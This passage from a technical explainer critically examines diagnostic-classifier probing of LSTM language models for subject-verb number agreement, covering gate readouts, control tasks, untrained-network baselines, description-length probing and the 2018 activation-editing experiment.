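$$w \cdot z_t = (W_f^\top w) \cdot x_t + (V_f^\top w) \cdot h_{t-1} + w \cdot b_f,$$

plus its own constant. A linear readout of the gate before its sigmoid is therefore a linear readout of the current input and the previous hidden state. Given those two vectors, the gate adds exactly zero linear usable information about number, whatever the network has learned.

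The next question is how much of the previous hidden state a classifier can recover from the gate. Let $v$ be a direction that separates singular from plural in $h_{t-1}$. To read along it, the classifier needs weights for which $V_f^\top w = v$. If $V_f$ is invertible, such weights exist for every direction, and they give

$$w \cdot z_t = v \cdot h_{t-1} + (W_f^\top w) \cdot x_t + \text{constant}.$$

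In the language model, $V_f$ is a $650 \times 650$ matrix, and a square matrix with random, continuously distributed entries is invertible with probability 1. Training could still bring $V_f$ close to a non-invertible matrix, which would make some directions very hard to recover. The argument also applies to the input and output gates, because their equations have the same form.

A linear classifier can read number perfectly from the forget gate's pre-activation $z_t$ even when number barely affects the gate. Suppose a layer has two units and its previous hidden state is $(y, k)$, where $y$ is +1 for plural and −1 for singular and $k$ is unrelated to number. Suppose also that the weights turn this into $z_t = (0.2y + k,\; k)$. Subtracting the second entry from the first and multiplying by 5 gives $y$, so a linear classifier reads number perfectly. But when $k$ is 3, the first forget gate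 is 0.96 for plural and 0.94 for singular, and the second is 0.95 for both, so the gates preserve the cell almost equally well in either case.

The current word makes recovery harder because the weights that magnify the number signal fivefold in this example would also magnify the word's contribution. If the current word raised the first entry by 0.3, the readout would rise by 1.5, enough to make a singular read as a plural. A trained classifier needs weights that keep the number signal and cancel as much of the word's contribution as possible.

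Each gate is computed only from the previous hidden state and the current input. If a hidden state carries information about number, a classifier can therefore usually decode number from all three gates at the next timestep, whatever the gates do. Successful decoding from a gate does show that the previous hidden state, the current input or the two together carried information about number.

The derivation is exact only for $z_t$, whereas the classifiers of Giulianelli and colleagues read the gate values. The slope of the sigmoid at a gate value $f$ is $f(1-f)$, which is 0.25 for a gate at 0.5 and only 0.02 for a gate at 0.98. Differences in the state that produced a gate therefore change its value much less when the gate is nearly open. Applying $\log\big(f/(1-f)\big)$ to the saved values recovers $z_t$. But in 32-bit arithmetic, a $z_t$ above about 17 produces a gate of exactly 1, from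 which $z_t$ cannot be recovered.

The sigmoid is also a computation, so it can create linear usable information. A linear classifier given the gate values along with $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$ could do better than one given only $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$. That would show that the gate makes grammatical number easier to read, but not that the network benefits from it.

Even if suitable weights exist, a classifier also has to find them from a limited set of sentences, which is difficult if the gate reflects grammatical number only weakly. Usable information does not account for this difficulty. Hewitt and colleagues point to a complementary measure by Voita and Titov, minimum description length, which counts the bits needed to transmit both the classifier and the labels. A weak signal that requires very precise weights would score worse on that measure.

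### Content and function

A gate's content is what its values reveal about number, and its function is what it does to the number information in the cell. Suppose that one unit's memory cell holds +1 for plural and −1 for singular, that its input gate stays shut, and that its forget gate is 0.98 in every sentence. The forget gate's value then reveals nothing about number, but after five steps the cell keeps $0.98^5$, or 90%, of its value. With a forget gate of 0.5 throughout, it would keep only 3%. If other words did add values of up to 0.1 to the unit, a classifier could still read number easily from ±0.90 but not reliably from ±0.03.

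The forget gate at 0.98 is what keeps the number available, yet its values are the same for singular and plural, so no classifier could get number from them. The converse also occurs. If a forget gate is 0.9 for plural and 0.1 for singular but the cell holds 0, the gate reveals number perfectly and has no effect, because any multiple of 0 is 0. The table adds a gate that turns a uniform cell value into a number signal:

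| Forget gate, singular and plural | Cell at the start | Cell after five steps | Number decodable from the gate | Effect of the gate on number in the cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 and 0.98 | −1 and +1 | −0.90 and +0.90 | no | preserves it |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | −1 and +1 | −0.03 and +0.03 | no | nearly erases it |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | yes | none |
| 0.5 and 0.98 | +1 and +1 | +0.03 and +0.90 | yes | creates it |

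Trained networks can come close to the first case. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens from a set of 30. In a GRU with 1,024 units, the gates of different units closed sharply at different positions, freezing the token that had just entered those units. The researchers report that this pattern was consistent across all inputs, so the gates determined where the network stored each token without depending noticeably on which token it was. The paper reports no classifiers trained on the gates, and such classifiers could still have identified some tokens from small variations in the pattern.

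### Weak and strong classifiers

Hupkes and colleagues foresaw part of this problem and warned that gates need extra care. In their networks, a linear output layer takes the hidden state directly as input, so a linear classifier is a reasonable way to look for information there. A gate influences the output only after a multiplication and a non-linearity. They therefore suggested that a classifier for gates should be able to handle non-linear codes, but noted that such a classifier might infer features the network does not use, merely because the network projects low-dimensional word vectors into a much higher-dimensional space.

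A linear classifier may miss what a gate encodes, so a low score is weak evidence that the information is absent. A stronger classifier, however, may compute the number from any traces of the words in the gate. A perfect classifier would score the same on every component that preserves those traces, and the ranking of cell, hidden state and gates would disappear.

Pimentel and colleagues would accept this result, since they regard the distinction between learning a task and finding it in the representation as a false dichotomy. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of classifier family as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property, which must be justified on other grounds. For a forget gate, the LSTM's equations provide such grounds, because the network uses the gate only in the product $f_t \odot c_{t-1}$. A researcher could therefore test whether a linear classifier on $c_{t-1}$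 improves when it also receives this product.

In the table's third case, the product is 0 for both numbers, and the test would correctly find nothing. In the fourth, the test would find the number signal that the gate creates. But in the first, the product contains no information about number that the cell value doesn't already contain, so the test would miss a gate on which agreement may depend. Any classifier relies on differences between singular and plural sentences, and this gate has the same value in both, so its importance can be detected only by changing that value.

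A more powerful classifier does not always help, either, if it works differently from the network's own decoder. In GRUs with 64 units, Csordás and colleagues found a layered code in which the decoder has to remove each token before it can read the next. These GRUs repeated 97% of sequences without error, but neither a linear probe nor a multi-layer one could decode the whole sequence from the final state. A probe designed to remove one token at a time, as the decoder does, reached 98% accuracy.

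### What a failed linear readout means

How the network reads a component also affects how to interpret a linear classifier's failure. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that transformers have linear structure because many of their parts read information linearly. They prove that if a fixed weight vector has to recover a feature in every context, the relevant part of the state must lie in the same subspace each time. Much of this conclusion follows from the theorem's assumption that the feature is linearly decodable.

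Their experiment is more informative. They trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with a non-linear one. The network reached about 95% accuracy, but in some runs a linear probe on the same states reached only about 20%. In other runs the network happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded. So a network with a non-linear output layer can develop linear structure in its states, but it doesn't have to.

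This suggests different expectations for different parts of the LSTM. Just before the verb, the choice between *is* and *are* depends on a linear function of the second layer's hidden state. If the model reliably chooses the right form by a clear margin, a linear classifier should be able to read grammatical number from that state. Number need not be linearly readable from the gates, because the LSTM multiplies their values by other values. Strictly, it need not be linearly readable from the hidden state at earlier timesteps either, since several gates together can compute a non-linear function of that state.

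Lee and colleagues propose a definition that makes the scope of a failure explicit. A feature is linearly represented at a given location in a given model, over a given set of inputs, if there are weights $W$ and a constant $b$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(W a + b,\; y)\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

where $a$ is the activation vector, $y$ the feature's value, $\ell$ the loss and $\varepsilon$ the tolerance. With accuracy as the criterion, a gate that scores 0.86 meets the definition at a tolerance of 15% errors and fails it at 10%. A failure concerns only that component, those sentences and that choice of labels. Strictly, it does not even settle this much, because the definition asks whether suitable weights exist and training may not find them.

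The definition covers only the formation of a representation, and Lee and colleagues treat its use as a separate claim.

### When a gate represents number

Philosophers have drawn a similar line between carrying information about something and representing it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, brought this discussion to language models and proposed three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

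- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property.
- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** The activations can represent the property wrongly.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation (2025)* gives the example of a small network that has to judge, among other things, whether two faces show the same expression. One internal variable correlates with sameness, and the network needs its value to answer correctly. When the variable takes the value for "same" although the expressions differ, it is natural to say that the network misrepresents the faces, and this misrepresentation helps explain its wrong answer.

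A classifier that reads an LSTM's gate can provide evidence only for the information criterion. The gate at 0.98 in every sentence fails this criterion, so it does not represent number, even though the LSTM may depend on the gate. The gate that multiplies a cell value of 0 meets the information criterion but fails the use criterion. The gate that turns a uniform cell value into a number signal can meet all three criteria if the signal affects which verb the model predicts. If that gate took its plural value in a sentence about one key and the model then predicted *are*, the gate would have misrepresented the subject as plural.

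*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that the misrepresentation criterion is unnecessary because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains a system's successes or failures by itself. The paper also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about it less general. By her criteria, a gate could represent number when the LSTM chooses between *is* and *are* but not when it chooses between *it* and *they*. Evidence from the agreement test would then support a claim about verbs, and a researcher would have to test pronouns as well to claim more.

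## Comparisons with untrained networks, random labels and surface cues

Giulianelli and colleagues compared their classifiers with random guessing, which is easy to beat if the network retains any trace of its input words. A harder comparison removes the factor that is supposed to explain the classifier's accuracy and repeats the procedure. A researcher can probe an untrained LSTM, replace the real labels with random ones, or choose sentences that lack an easy cue to the answer. If accuracy hardly falls, the removed factor was not responsible for it.

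### Untrained LSTMs

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) tested which training task teaches an LSTM the most about syntax. They trained two-layer LSTMs to translate, predict the next word, reproduce their input or predict a neighbouring sentence. For comparison, they included LSTMs that kept their random initial weights.

Classifiers then used the hidden state at each word to predict the word's part of speech, which has 45 possible tags, and its supertag, which also describes how the word combines with its neighbours and has 1,327 possible values. The classifiers had a hidden layer of 1,000 units, and Zhang and Bowman trained them on all, 10% or 1% of the labelled sentences. The table gives accuracies in per cent for the best LSTM layer. The "lookup" columns show the accuracy of always giving a word its most frequent tag.

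| Classifier's training data | Part of speech, lookup | Untrained LSTM | Best trained LSTM | Supertag, lookup | Untrained LSTM | Best trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

With all the data, untrained LSTMs achieved more than half of the best trained LSTM's advantage over the lookup, and did slightly better than LSTMs trained to reproduce their input. With 1% of the data, the untrained LSTMs fell below the lookup on both tasks, while the best trained LSTM lost only two points on parts of speech and nine on supertags.

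Zhang and Bowman suspected that a classifier with plenty of data learns to recognise the neighbouring words from the state and memorises which tags go with which word combinations. To test this, they trained classifiers to identify a word several positions away, choosing from about 1,000 words of medium frequency. The untrained LSTMs did better than all the trained ones on this task, so the trained networks' advantage in tagging cannot come from a better record of the words.

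The 2018 agreement study used 1,000 training sentences, an amount between the 1% and 10% conditions, where the untrained LSTMs already performed much worse than they did with more training data. But number has only two values, so a classifier may need fewer sentences to learn it than to learn 45 tags. The tagging results therefore cannot show what an untrained LSTM would have scored on number.

### Why random weights preserve words

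The LSTM equations explain how a network can keep a record of words without training. Zhang and Bowman drew the initial weights from between −0.1 and 0.1 and set all the constants to zero. The inputs to the gates are then close to 0, so every gate is close to 0.5. For small values, $\tanh(z)$ is approximately $z$, and the equation for the memory cell becomes

$$c_t \approx \tfrac{1}{2} c_{t-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(W_c x_t + V_c h_{t-1}\big), \qquad h_t \approx \tfrac{1}{2} c_t.$$

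Substituting the second expression into the first and unrolling it over earlier words gives

$$c_t \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{k \ge 0} M^k W_c x_{t-k}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2} I + \tfrac{1}{4} V_c.$$

The cell is thus a sum of traces, one for each word so far. The random matrix $W_c$ gives different words different traces. At every step, the first part of $M$ halves a trace and the second part adds a randomly mixed copy, so a word's trace depends on how long ago the word came. A classifier trained on enough examples can learn these traces and recover nearby words.

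Engineers have long used this property in reservoir computing, where they leave a recurrent network's random weights fixed and train only a classifier on its state. Zhang and Bowman cite applications to speech recognition, language modelling and time-series prediction.

The approximation also suggests how an untrained LSTM would process the sentence about the key. This assumes that its word vectors come from a trained model and mark number along one shared direction, and it ignores $V_c$. At timestep 5, the trace of *key* has halved five times, to 1/32 of its original strength. The trace of *cabinets* has halved only twice, to 1/4, so it is eight times as strong. A classifier that reads the shared direction would be right at the subject, wrong after the attractor, and right again at the verb, because the verb itself marks number.

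That curve resembles the one for the sentences the trained model got wrong, so an untrained network could reproduce the two peaks and the drop at the attractor. The recovery before the verb, in the sentences the trained model got right, would be harder to reproduce, because gates that stay near 0.5 for every word cannot prevent a later noun from interfering with the subject's number. A classifier trained on timestep 5 alone might still succeed, because $V_c$ gives the subject's trace a distinct pattern at that distance.

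### Random labels for each word

An untrained network shows how much accuracy is possible without training the LSTM. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked instead how much the classifier can learn by itself. In their control task, every word form gets a random tag and keeps it in all contexts. If *key* draws "adverb", the correct answer for *key* is always "adverb". No rule of grammar predicts these tags, so the classifier must recognise each word from the state and memorise its tag. The researchers drew the random tags in the same proportions as the real ones, which keeps the chance level similar. They then defined

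$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

They applied the test to ELMo, the language model with two bidirectional LSTM layers. Besides parts of speech, they tested whether a classifier could find each word's head, the word on which it depends grammatically. In the control for this second task, every word form attaches at random to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The results for ELMo's first LSTM layer, with standard classifier settings, were as follows:

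| Task | Classifier | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Head of the word | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Head of the word | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Head of the word | Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

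On part-of-speech tagging, adding a hidden layer to the linear classifier raised real accuracy by 0.1 points and accuracy on random labels by more than 20 points. Even the linear classifier memorised enough random labels to reach 71.2% accuracy on them. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity, the gap between real and random-label accuracy, from 4.5 to 16.6 points and lowered real accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual way to regularise such classifiers, did not consistently help.

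The classifier with a hidden layer often labelled *Systems* in *Environmental Systems Co.* as a plural proper noun, although the treebank treats it as part of a singular name. The linear classifier made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the classifier with a hidden layer combined evidence that the word was plural with evidence that it was a name, producing a category that the network itself may not have represented.

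Selectivity can also reveal a difference that accuracy hides. Hewitt and Liang ran an untrained bidirectional LSTM on ELMo's trained word vectors and compared it with both LSTM layers of ELMo:

| Representation | Part of speech, linear classifier | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first LSTM layer | 97.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second LSTM layer | 96.6 | 31.4 |

The classifier predicts parts of speech about as accurately from a network with random weights as from ELMo's second layer. The second layer has higher selectivity, meaning that the same classifier had more trouble identifying words from it, so Hewitt and Liang conclude that the classifier must have relied on something the layer had learned about parts of speech. By the same reasoning, accuracy may be slightly higher on the first layer than on the second because words are easier to identify from it, rather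 than because it encodes parts of speech better.

A researcher could adapt the control task to agreement by giving every subject noun a random label and training a classifier to predict it from the state at *over*. High accuracy would mean that the state still identifies the noun five words later and that the classifier has enough capacity to memorise each noun's label. Low selectivity would not necessarily count against the LSTM, because a memory cell could support correct agreement by preserving either the whole noun or only its number. Random labels are easier to learn from a cell that preserves the whole noun, so selectivity tends to be higher when the cell preserves only number. This makes selectivity useful for a claim about number as such, but not for one about memory in general.

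### Measuring effort in bits

Zhang and Bowman had to reduce the training data to separate trained from untrained networks, and Hewitt and Liang had to choose the classifier's size carefully. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that requires neither adjustment. It is the number of bits a sender needs to transmit the labels to a receiver when both have the activations.

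In the *online code*, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The receiver knows nothing at first, so each label in the first block of $t_1$ costs $\log_2 K$ bits, where $K$ is the number of possible labels. Both sides then train the same classifier on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. After every block, they retrain the classifier on the larger set. With blocks ending at $t_1, \dots, t_S$, the total is

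$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i\big(y_{t_i+1}, \dots, y_{t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1}, \dots, x_{t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where $p_i$ is the classifier trained on the first $t_i$ labels.

Suppose classifiers trained on two components of an LSTM reach the same final accuracy on 1,000 sentences. In both cases, encoding the labels of the first 100 sentences takes one bit each. With the first component, the classifier then gives the correct grammatical number a probability of 0.95, so the other 900 labels take 67 bits and the total is 167. With the second, the probability is 0.6 until the classifier has seen 800 sentences and 0.95 afterwards, and the total is 631 bits. The first result would be typical of a simple rule that holds for all nouns, and the second of a classifier that has to learn the nouns separately.

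Voita and Titov also tested a *variational code*, which charges directly for the classifier's weights:

$$L = \text{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta} \sum_n \log_2 p_\theta(y_n \mid x_n).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a distribution over weights that both sides agree on in advance, and $\beta$ is the distribution after training. The KL divergence between them measures how much information the weights contain. A weight that can vary widely without harm takes few bits to transmit, because it needs little precision.

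They applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment, using a classifier with two hidden layers. These are the results for the online code:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Kilobits, real labels | Kilobits, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First LSTM layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second LSTM layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

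For the first LSTM layer, the classifier's accuracies on real and random labels differ by less than six points, but the description lengths differ more than fivefold. For the word vectors, the two measures disagree. The classifier was more accurate on the random labels, because a random label depends only on the word, whereas the real tag of *love* depends on its context, but the real labels still took far fewer bits to transmit. The variational code showed the same pattern, with 85 kilobits for the real labels and 470 for the random ones at the first LSTM layer. Both codes gave stable results when Voita and Titov changed the classifier's size.

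Description length separated real from random labels without tuning. It also explains why reducing the training data had worked for Zhang and Bowman, because a classifier can learn a rule from a few examples if the network's states follow that rule in a simple way.

### Random networks as a statistical test

Researchers are again calling for interpretability studies of all kinds to include comparisons with random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. They deliberately did not correct for testing thousands of locations at once, and standard software reported brain regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures. The paper collects reports of similar false findings from several methods for explaining neural networks, which gave plausible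 results even when the networks had random weights.

For classifiers, it proposes a test with $B$ randomly initialised copies of the network. The researcher repeats the whole analysis on each copy and computes

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network}}{B + 1}.$$

If the trained network beats all 20 untrained copies of the LSTM, $\hat{p}$ is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Training a small classifier on each copy would take little compute.

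The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, using 100 randomly initialised networks for each. In the first, linear classifiers predicted from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive. Accuracy was clearly above chance at every layer but never significantly different from that of the random networks, although later layers came closer to a significant difference. Random networks do well on this task because a single word like *terrible* is often enough to classify a review, and their activations preserve information about which words appear. When the classifiers predicted parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers did better than the random networks.

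The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. The random versions kept the model's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in location. This fell to about 38% by the last layer in the random versions and rose slightly in the trained model. The difference between the trained and random models was statistically large, but most of the geographical information was already in the word vectors.

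Full randomisation is only one of several baselines that the paper lists. A researcher can randomise a single block of the network, shuffle the labels, use a partly trained version or rotate the activations at random. A rotation would be no use for the number classifiers. If $R$ is the rotation, then

$$(Rw) \cdot (Ra) = w \cdot a,$$

so a linear classifier can reach exactly the same accuracy on the rotated activations. Rotation is a suitable baseline for claims about single units, because it spreads the content of each unit over all the others.

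Claims about the directions of classifiers also need a random baseline. Two random directions in 650 dimensions are usually almost at right angles, with a cosine between about −0.08 and 0.08 in 95% of cases. Finding that the weights of the classifiers trained at timesteps 0 and 4 are almost at right angles therefore does not by itself show that the network uses separate codes. Lee and colleagues report that a similar observation weakened an earlier claim about language models, which had treated right angles between concepts as a sign that the concepts were independent.

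### Surface cues in the agreement sentences

Even a well-chosen network baseline does not show which words the classifier relied on. In the 2018 study, accuracy was already above chance at the word before the subject. Hupkes suggests, but did not test, that earlier words can reveal the subject's number. For example, only a singular noun can follow *a*.

Even a rare cue of this kind can have a large effect on accuracy. Suppose that half of 100 subjects are singular and that *a* precedes 20 of these. A classifier that answers "singular" after *a* and "plural" otherwise is 70% accurate, because it gets those 20 and all 50 plural subjects right. Unequal numbers of singular and plural subjects could also explain part of the early accuracy. Using equal numbers would rule this out, and using sentences in which the subject follows *the* would remove most of the cues from earlier words.

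The determiner still matters after the subject. If the LSTM stores the number that *a* implies, a classifier at *over* may be reading a record of the determiner rather than of the noun. This record would be useful for agreement, so the result would not be spurious, but accuracy at *over* is not evidence about the noun alone.

Subject nouns that occur in both the training and test sentences are another possible shortcut. A logistic regression on 650 values can fit any labelling of 651 vectors that have no special alignment with each other, and it can almost always fit random labels on 1,000 such vectors perfectly. A classifier trained on one timestep of 1,000 sentences therefore has enough parameters to learn that *key* is singular and *cabinets* plural as unrelated facts.

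If $s$ is the share of test sentences whose subject noun also occurred in training, and both numbers are equally common, perfect memorisation would give an accuracy of

$$s + \frac{1-s}{2}.$$

With an overlap of 72%, this comes to 86%, which is also the average score of the second layer's forget gate on correct sentences. The classifiers probably did not work this way, since memorisation requires the noun to be readable at every timestep, but the score alone is not enough to rule it out.

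The number of examples also needs care. When a researcher takes $m$ vectors from each sentence and their errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, $n$ vectors provide about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Nine vectors from each of 100 test sentences make 900, but with a correlation of 0.5 they are worth only 180. Sentences with the same subject noun may share errors as well. To estimate the uncertainty, a researcher can resample whole sentences, or all the sentences with a given noun together, and recompute the accuracy each time.

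### Controls for gates and timesteps

For the agreement classifiers, four controls would answer different questions:

| Control | Design | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out nouns | no subject noun occurs in both training and test sentences, in either its singular or its plural form | a large drop in accuracy means that the classifier had memorised nouns |
| Random labels by noun | every noun form keeps one random label, with the two labels as common as in the real data | high accuracy means that the classifier can identify and memorise nouns |
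| Untrained LSTM | trained word vectors, random weights in both LSTM layers | equal accuracy means that the words and a generic memory are enough |
| Random gate | random weights applied to the trained gate's own inputs | equal accuracy means that the gate's score reflects its inputs |

The first two controls need separate test sets. A classifier cannot predict the random label of a noun it has never seen, so the control task would give chance accuracy on held-out nouns by design.

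Testing on held-out nouns cannot replace a comparison with an untrained LSTM. If trained word vectors mark plurals the same way for all nouns, a classifier can generalise to new nouns even when the LSTM's own weights are random. The comparison should cover every timestep and every cell of the temporal generalisation matrix. In the sentences used for the matrix, the label can be inferred from the attractor's number, so a classifier trained on an untrained LSTM's states might score highly from timestep 3 onwards.

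For the random gate, the trained LSTM runs as usual with its own gates. Beside each forget gate, the researcher computes

$$g_t = \sigma(A x_t + B h_{t-1} + b)$$

with random matrices $A$ and $B$, and never feeds $g_t$ back into the network. The inputs to the sigmoid should have the same average and spread as in the trained gate, unit by unit. Otherwise the random gate might be easier to read merely because its values stay further from 0 and 1. Since a gate computed from a state that encodes number will usually pass number on, the random gate would probably come close to the trained one. Any advantage of the trained gate over many random ones would be evidence that training had made number more readable there.

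Hewitt and Liang combined random labels with an untrained LSTM in their study of parts of speech. Hupkes discusses control tasks in her chapter on the 2018 number-agreement experiments but does not run one. The scores from those experiments therefore have no baseline of this kind, which matters most for the gates.

### What a tie with a random network means

A trained LSTM may represent number even if a classifier does no better on its states than on those of an untrained one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against inferring from its own part-of-speech results that the information is absent. Information that is easy to read from the word vectors can survive random layers, so the layers that failed the test may still contain plenty of it. The difference between the trained and random networks measures what training has added.

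A network can also depend on information that was readable before training. For example, the grammatical number of *key* is available from its word vector, and a trained LSTM may use it from there. In reservoir computing, random weights preserve the input and only the final readout is trained, so the predictions depend on what those weights preserve. So if a diagnostic classifier scores the same on a trained network as on an untrained one, that is not evidence that the property is irrelevant to the trained network.

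A classifier that beats every control shows that a network encodes a property, but the network may not use it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy's *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021) for this point. Random LSTMs illustrate it, since they have no task but retain enough information about their words to support accurate classifiers. A network trained on a task where grammatical number is irrelevant could likewise encode number along with the noun.

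The 2025 paper describes such cases as a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim. It also argues that better methods do not remove the need for a general statistical framework. Many of the proposed improvements, including restrictions on the classifier's size, are themselves statistical remedies for particular methods, and they are easier to apply consistently when treated that way. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses. By that standard, the 2018 curves were a reasonable way to find where to look, but the claim that some components are the most specialised for number needed a baseline.

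Hupkes similarly objects to control tasks because high accuracy on random labels shows only that a classifier could have computed the answer by itself, not that it did so on the real task. She therefore preferred to use the classifier to change the network's activations and observe whether the network's choice of verb changed.

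## Changing the state along a classifier's direction

In the last experiment of their 2018 study, Giulianelli and colleagues paused the LSTM just after the subject and shifted its activations slightly in the direction that made a diagnostic classifier more likely to predict the correct number. When the LSTM processed the rest of the sentence, it chose the right verb form more often than without the change. They concluded that the classifiers had found features the LSTM uses. That conclusion depends on whether other changes to the state would have had the same effect.

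### The 2018 edit

The experiment needed four classifiers, one for the hidden state and one for the memory cell of each layer. Giulianelli and colleagues trained them on Wikipedia sentences with an attractor three words after the subject, but do not say whether the training vectors came from every timestep or only from the subject. They then edited the sentences of the 2018 test set as follows.

1. The LSTM reads the sentence up to and including the subject, for example *The key*.
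2. Each classifier computes the probability $p$ that the verb is plural from its own activation vector $a$.
3. The researcher compares $p$ with the correct label $y$, which is 1 for plural and 0 for singular, and computes how the classifier's error would change if the activations changed.
4. All four vectors move a step in the direction that reduces the error.
5. The LSTM continues from the edited state, and the researcher compares the probabilities of the two verb forms as usual.

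Unlike in training, the classifier's weights stay fixed here and the activations change. If the error is the cross-entropy of a logistic classifier, its gradient with respect to the activations is

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial a} = (p - y)\,w,$$

and the update with step size $\eta = 0.5$ is

$$a' = a - \eta\,(p - y)\,w = a + 0.5\,(y - p)\,w.$$

(The paper names the delta rule without writing out the error. A squared error would add a factor of $p(1-p)$ and make every step smaller.)

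Every edit therefore moves the state along the classifier's weight vector $w$, by an amount that grows with the classifier's error. For the singular subject *key*, a classifier that gives plural a probability of 0.8 causes a shift of $-0.4w$, and one that gives it 0.05 causes a shift of only $-0.025w$. The classifier's score changes by $0.5\,(y-p)\,\|w\|^2$, so the effect also depends on the length of the weight vector, which the paper does not report. With $\|w\|^2 = 1$, the probability of 0.8 falls to 0.73, and with $\|w\|^2 = 4$ it falls to 0.45, which reverses the classifier's prediction.

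A shift in the memory cell at the subject can reach the verb because the forget gates carry it from word to word, and it lasts in units whose gates stay near 1. A shift in the hidden state can last only through its effect on the gates and the candidate at the next word. Because the four edits are separate, they also break the relation $h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$ between hidden state and cell, which puts the network in a state that no sentence would produce.

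### Three sentences and eighteen

The accuracies correspond to these counts:

| Test sentences | Without the edit | With the edit | Net gain | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32 of 41 (78.1%) | 35 of 41 (85.4%) | 3 | 6 |
| Nonsense | 261 of 369 (70.7%) | 279 of 369 (75.6%) | 18 | 90 |

Giulianelli and colleagues print one sentence in full, *An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests*. They label the values for each word as perplexities, but the values are negative and look like logarithms of probabilities. If they are natural logarithms, the model at first gave *suggest* a slightly higher probability than *suggests*, although the sentence has no attractor and begins with the singular *An*. After the edit, *suggests* was about twice as probable as *suggest*, mostly because the probability of *suggest* fell by about half. The probability of *suggests* rose by only 6%.

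A gain of three sentences is weak evidence by itself. If the edit had no systematic effect, any result that changed would be as likely to get worse as better. With exactly three changes, all three would then be improvements one time in eight. With five changes, at least four would be improvements 19% of the time, so the same net gain would be even less surprising if the edit repaired four sentences and spoiled one. The paper gives only the totals, so the number of spoiled sentences is unknown.

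The gain of 18 nonsense sentences looks much more convincing than the result on the originals, but the 369 nonsense sentences are not independent. They are nine variants of each of the 41 originals. If they were independent, the probability of such a result by chance would be below one in 250,000 with 18 repairs and no new errors, and about 5% with 63 repairs and 45 new errors. But variants of the same original share its structure, function words and subject number, so an edit that repairs one may well repair the others. Repairing all nine variants of two originals would be enough to produce the whole gain. If results for variants of the same original had a correlation of 0.5, the 369 sentences would carry about as much information as 74 independent ones. The nonsense result is also not separate confirmation of the result on the originals.

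The choice of step size could also have inflated the gain. Giulianelli and colleagues chose 0.5 "empirically" but don't say which sentences they used to decide. If they tried several values on the test set and kept the best, that choice may account for some of the gain of three sentences.

They also tested whether the edit made the model worse at predicting other words. On a small corpus, the model predicted them about as well with the edit as without it.

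### Why the gates became easier to classify

The classifiers predicted grammatical number more accurately from the edited vectors, as the update guarantees. The improvement lasted through the following words and sometimes grew. It also appeared in the unedited gates.

This is almost unavoidable one timestep after the subject, because the LSTM computes its gates from the edited hidden state and every shift has the sign of the correct label.

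The later timesteps are more informative. Giulianelli and colleagues applied their existing classifiers to the edited states instead of training new ones, which could have learned to detect any leftover mark of the edit. The existing classifiers had learned how number appears in unedited sentences, so their higher accuracy at these timesteps suggests that the LSTM carried the added signal forward in its usual form. Applying the same classifiers to the gates after an equally large change along another direction would show how much of this effect is specific to the classifier's direction.

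### The supplied answer and the missing controls

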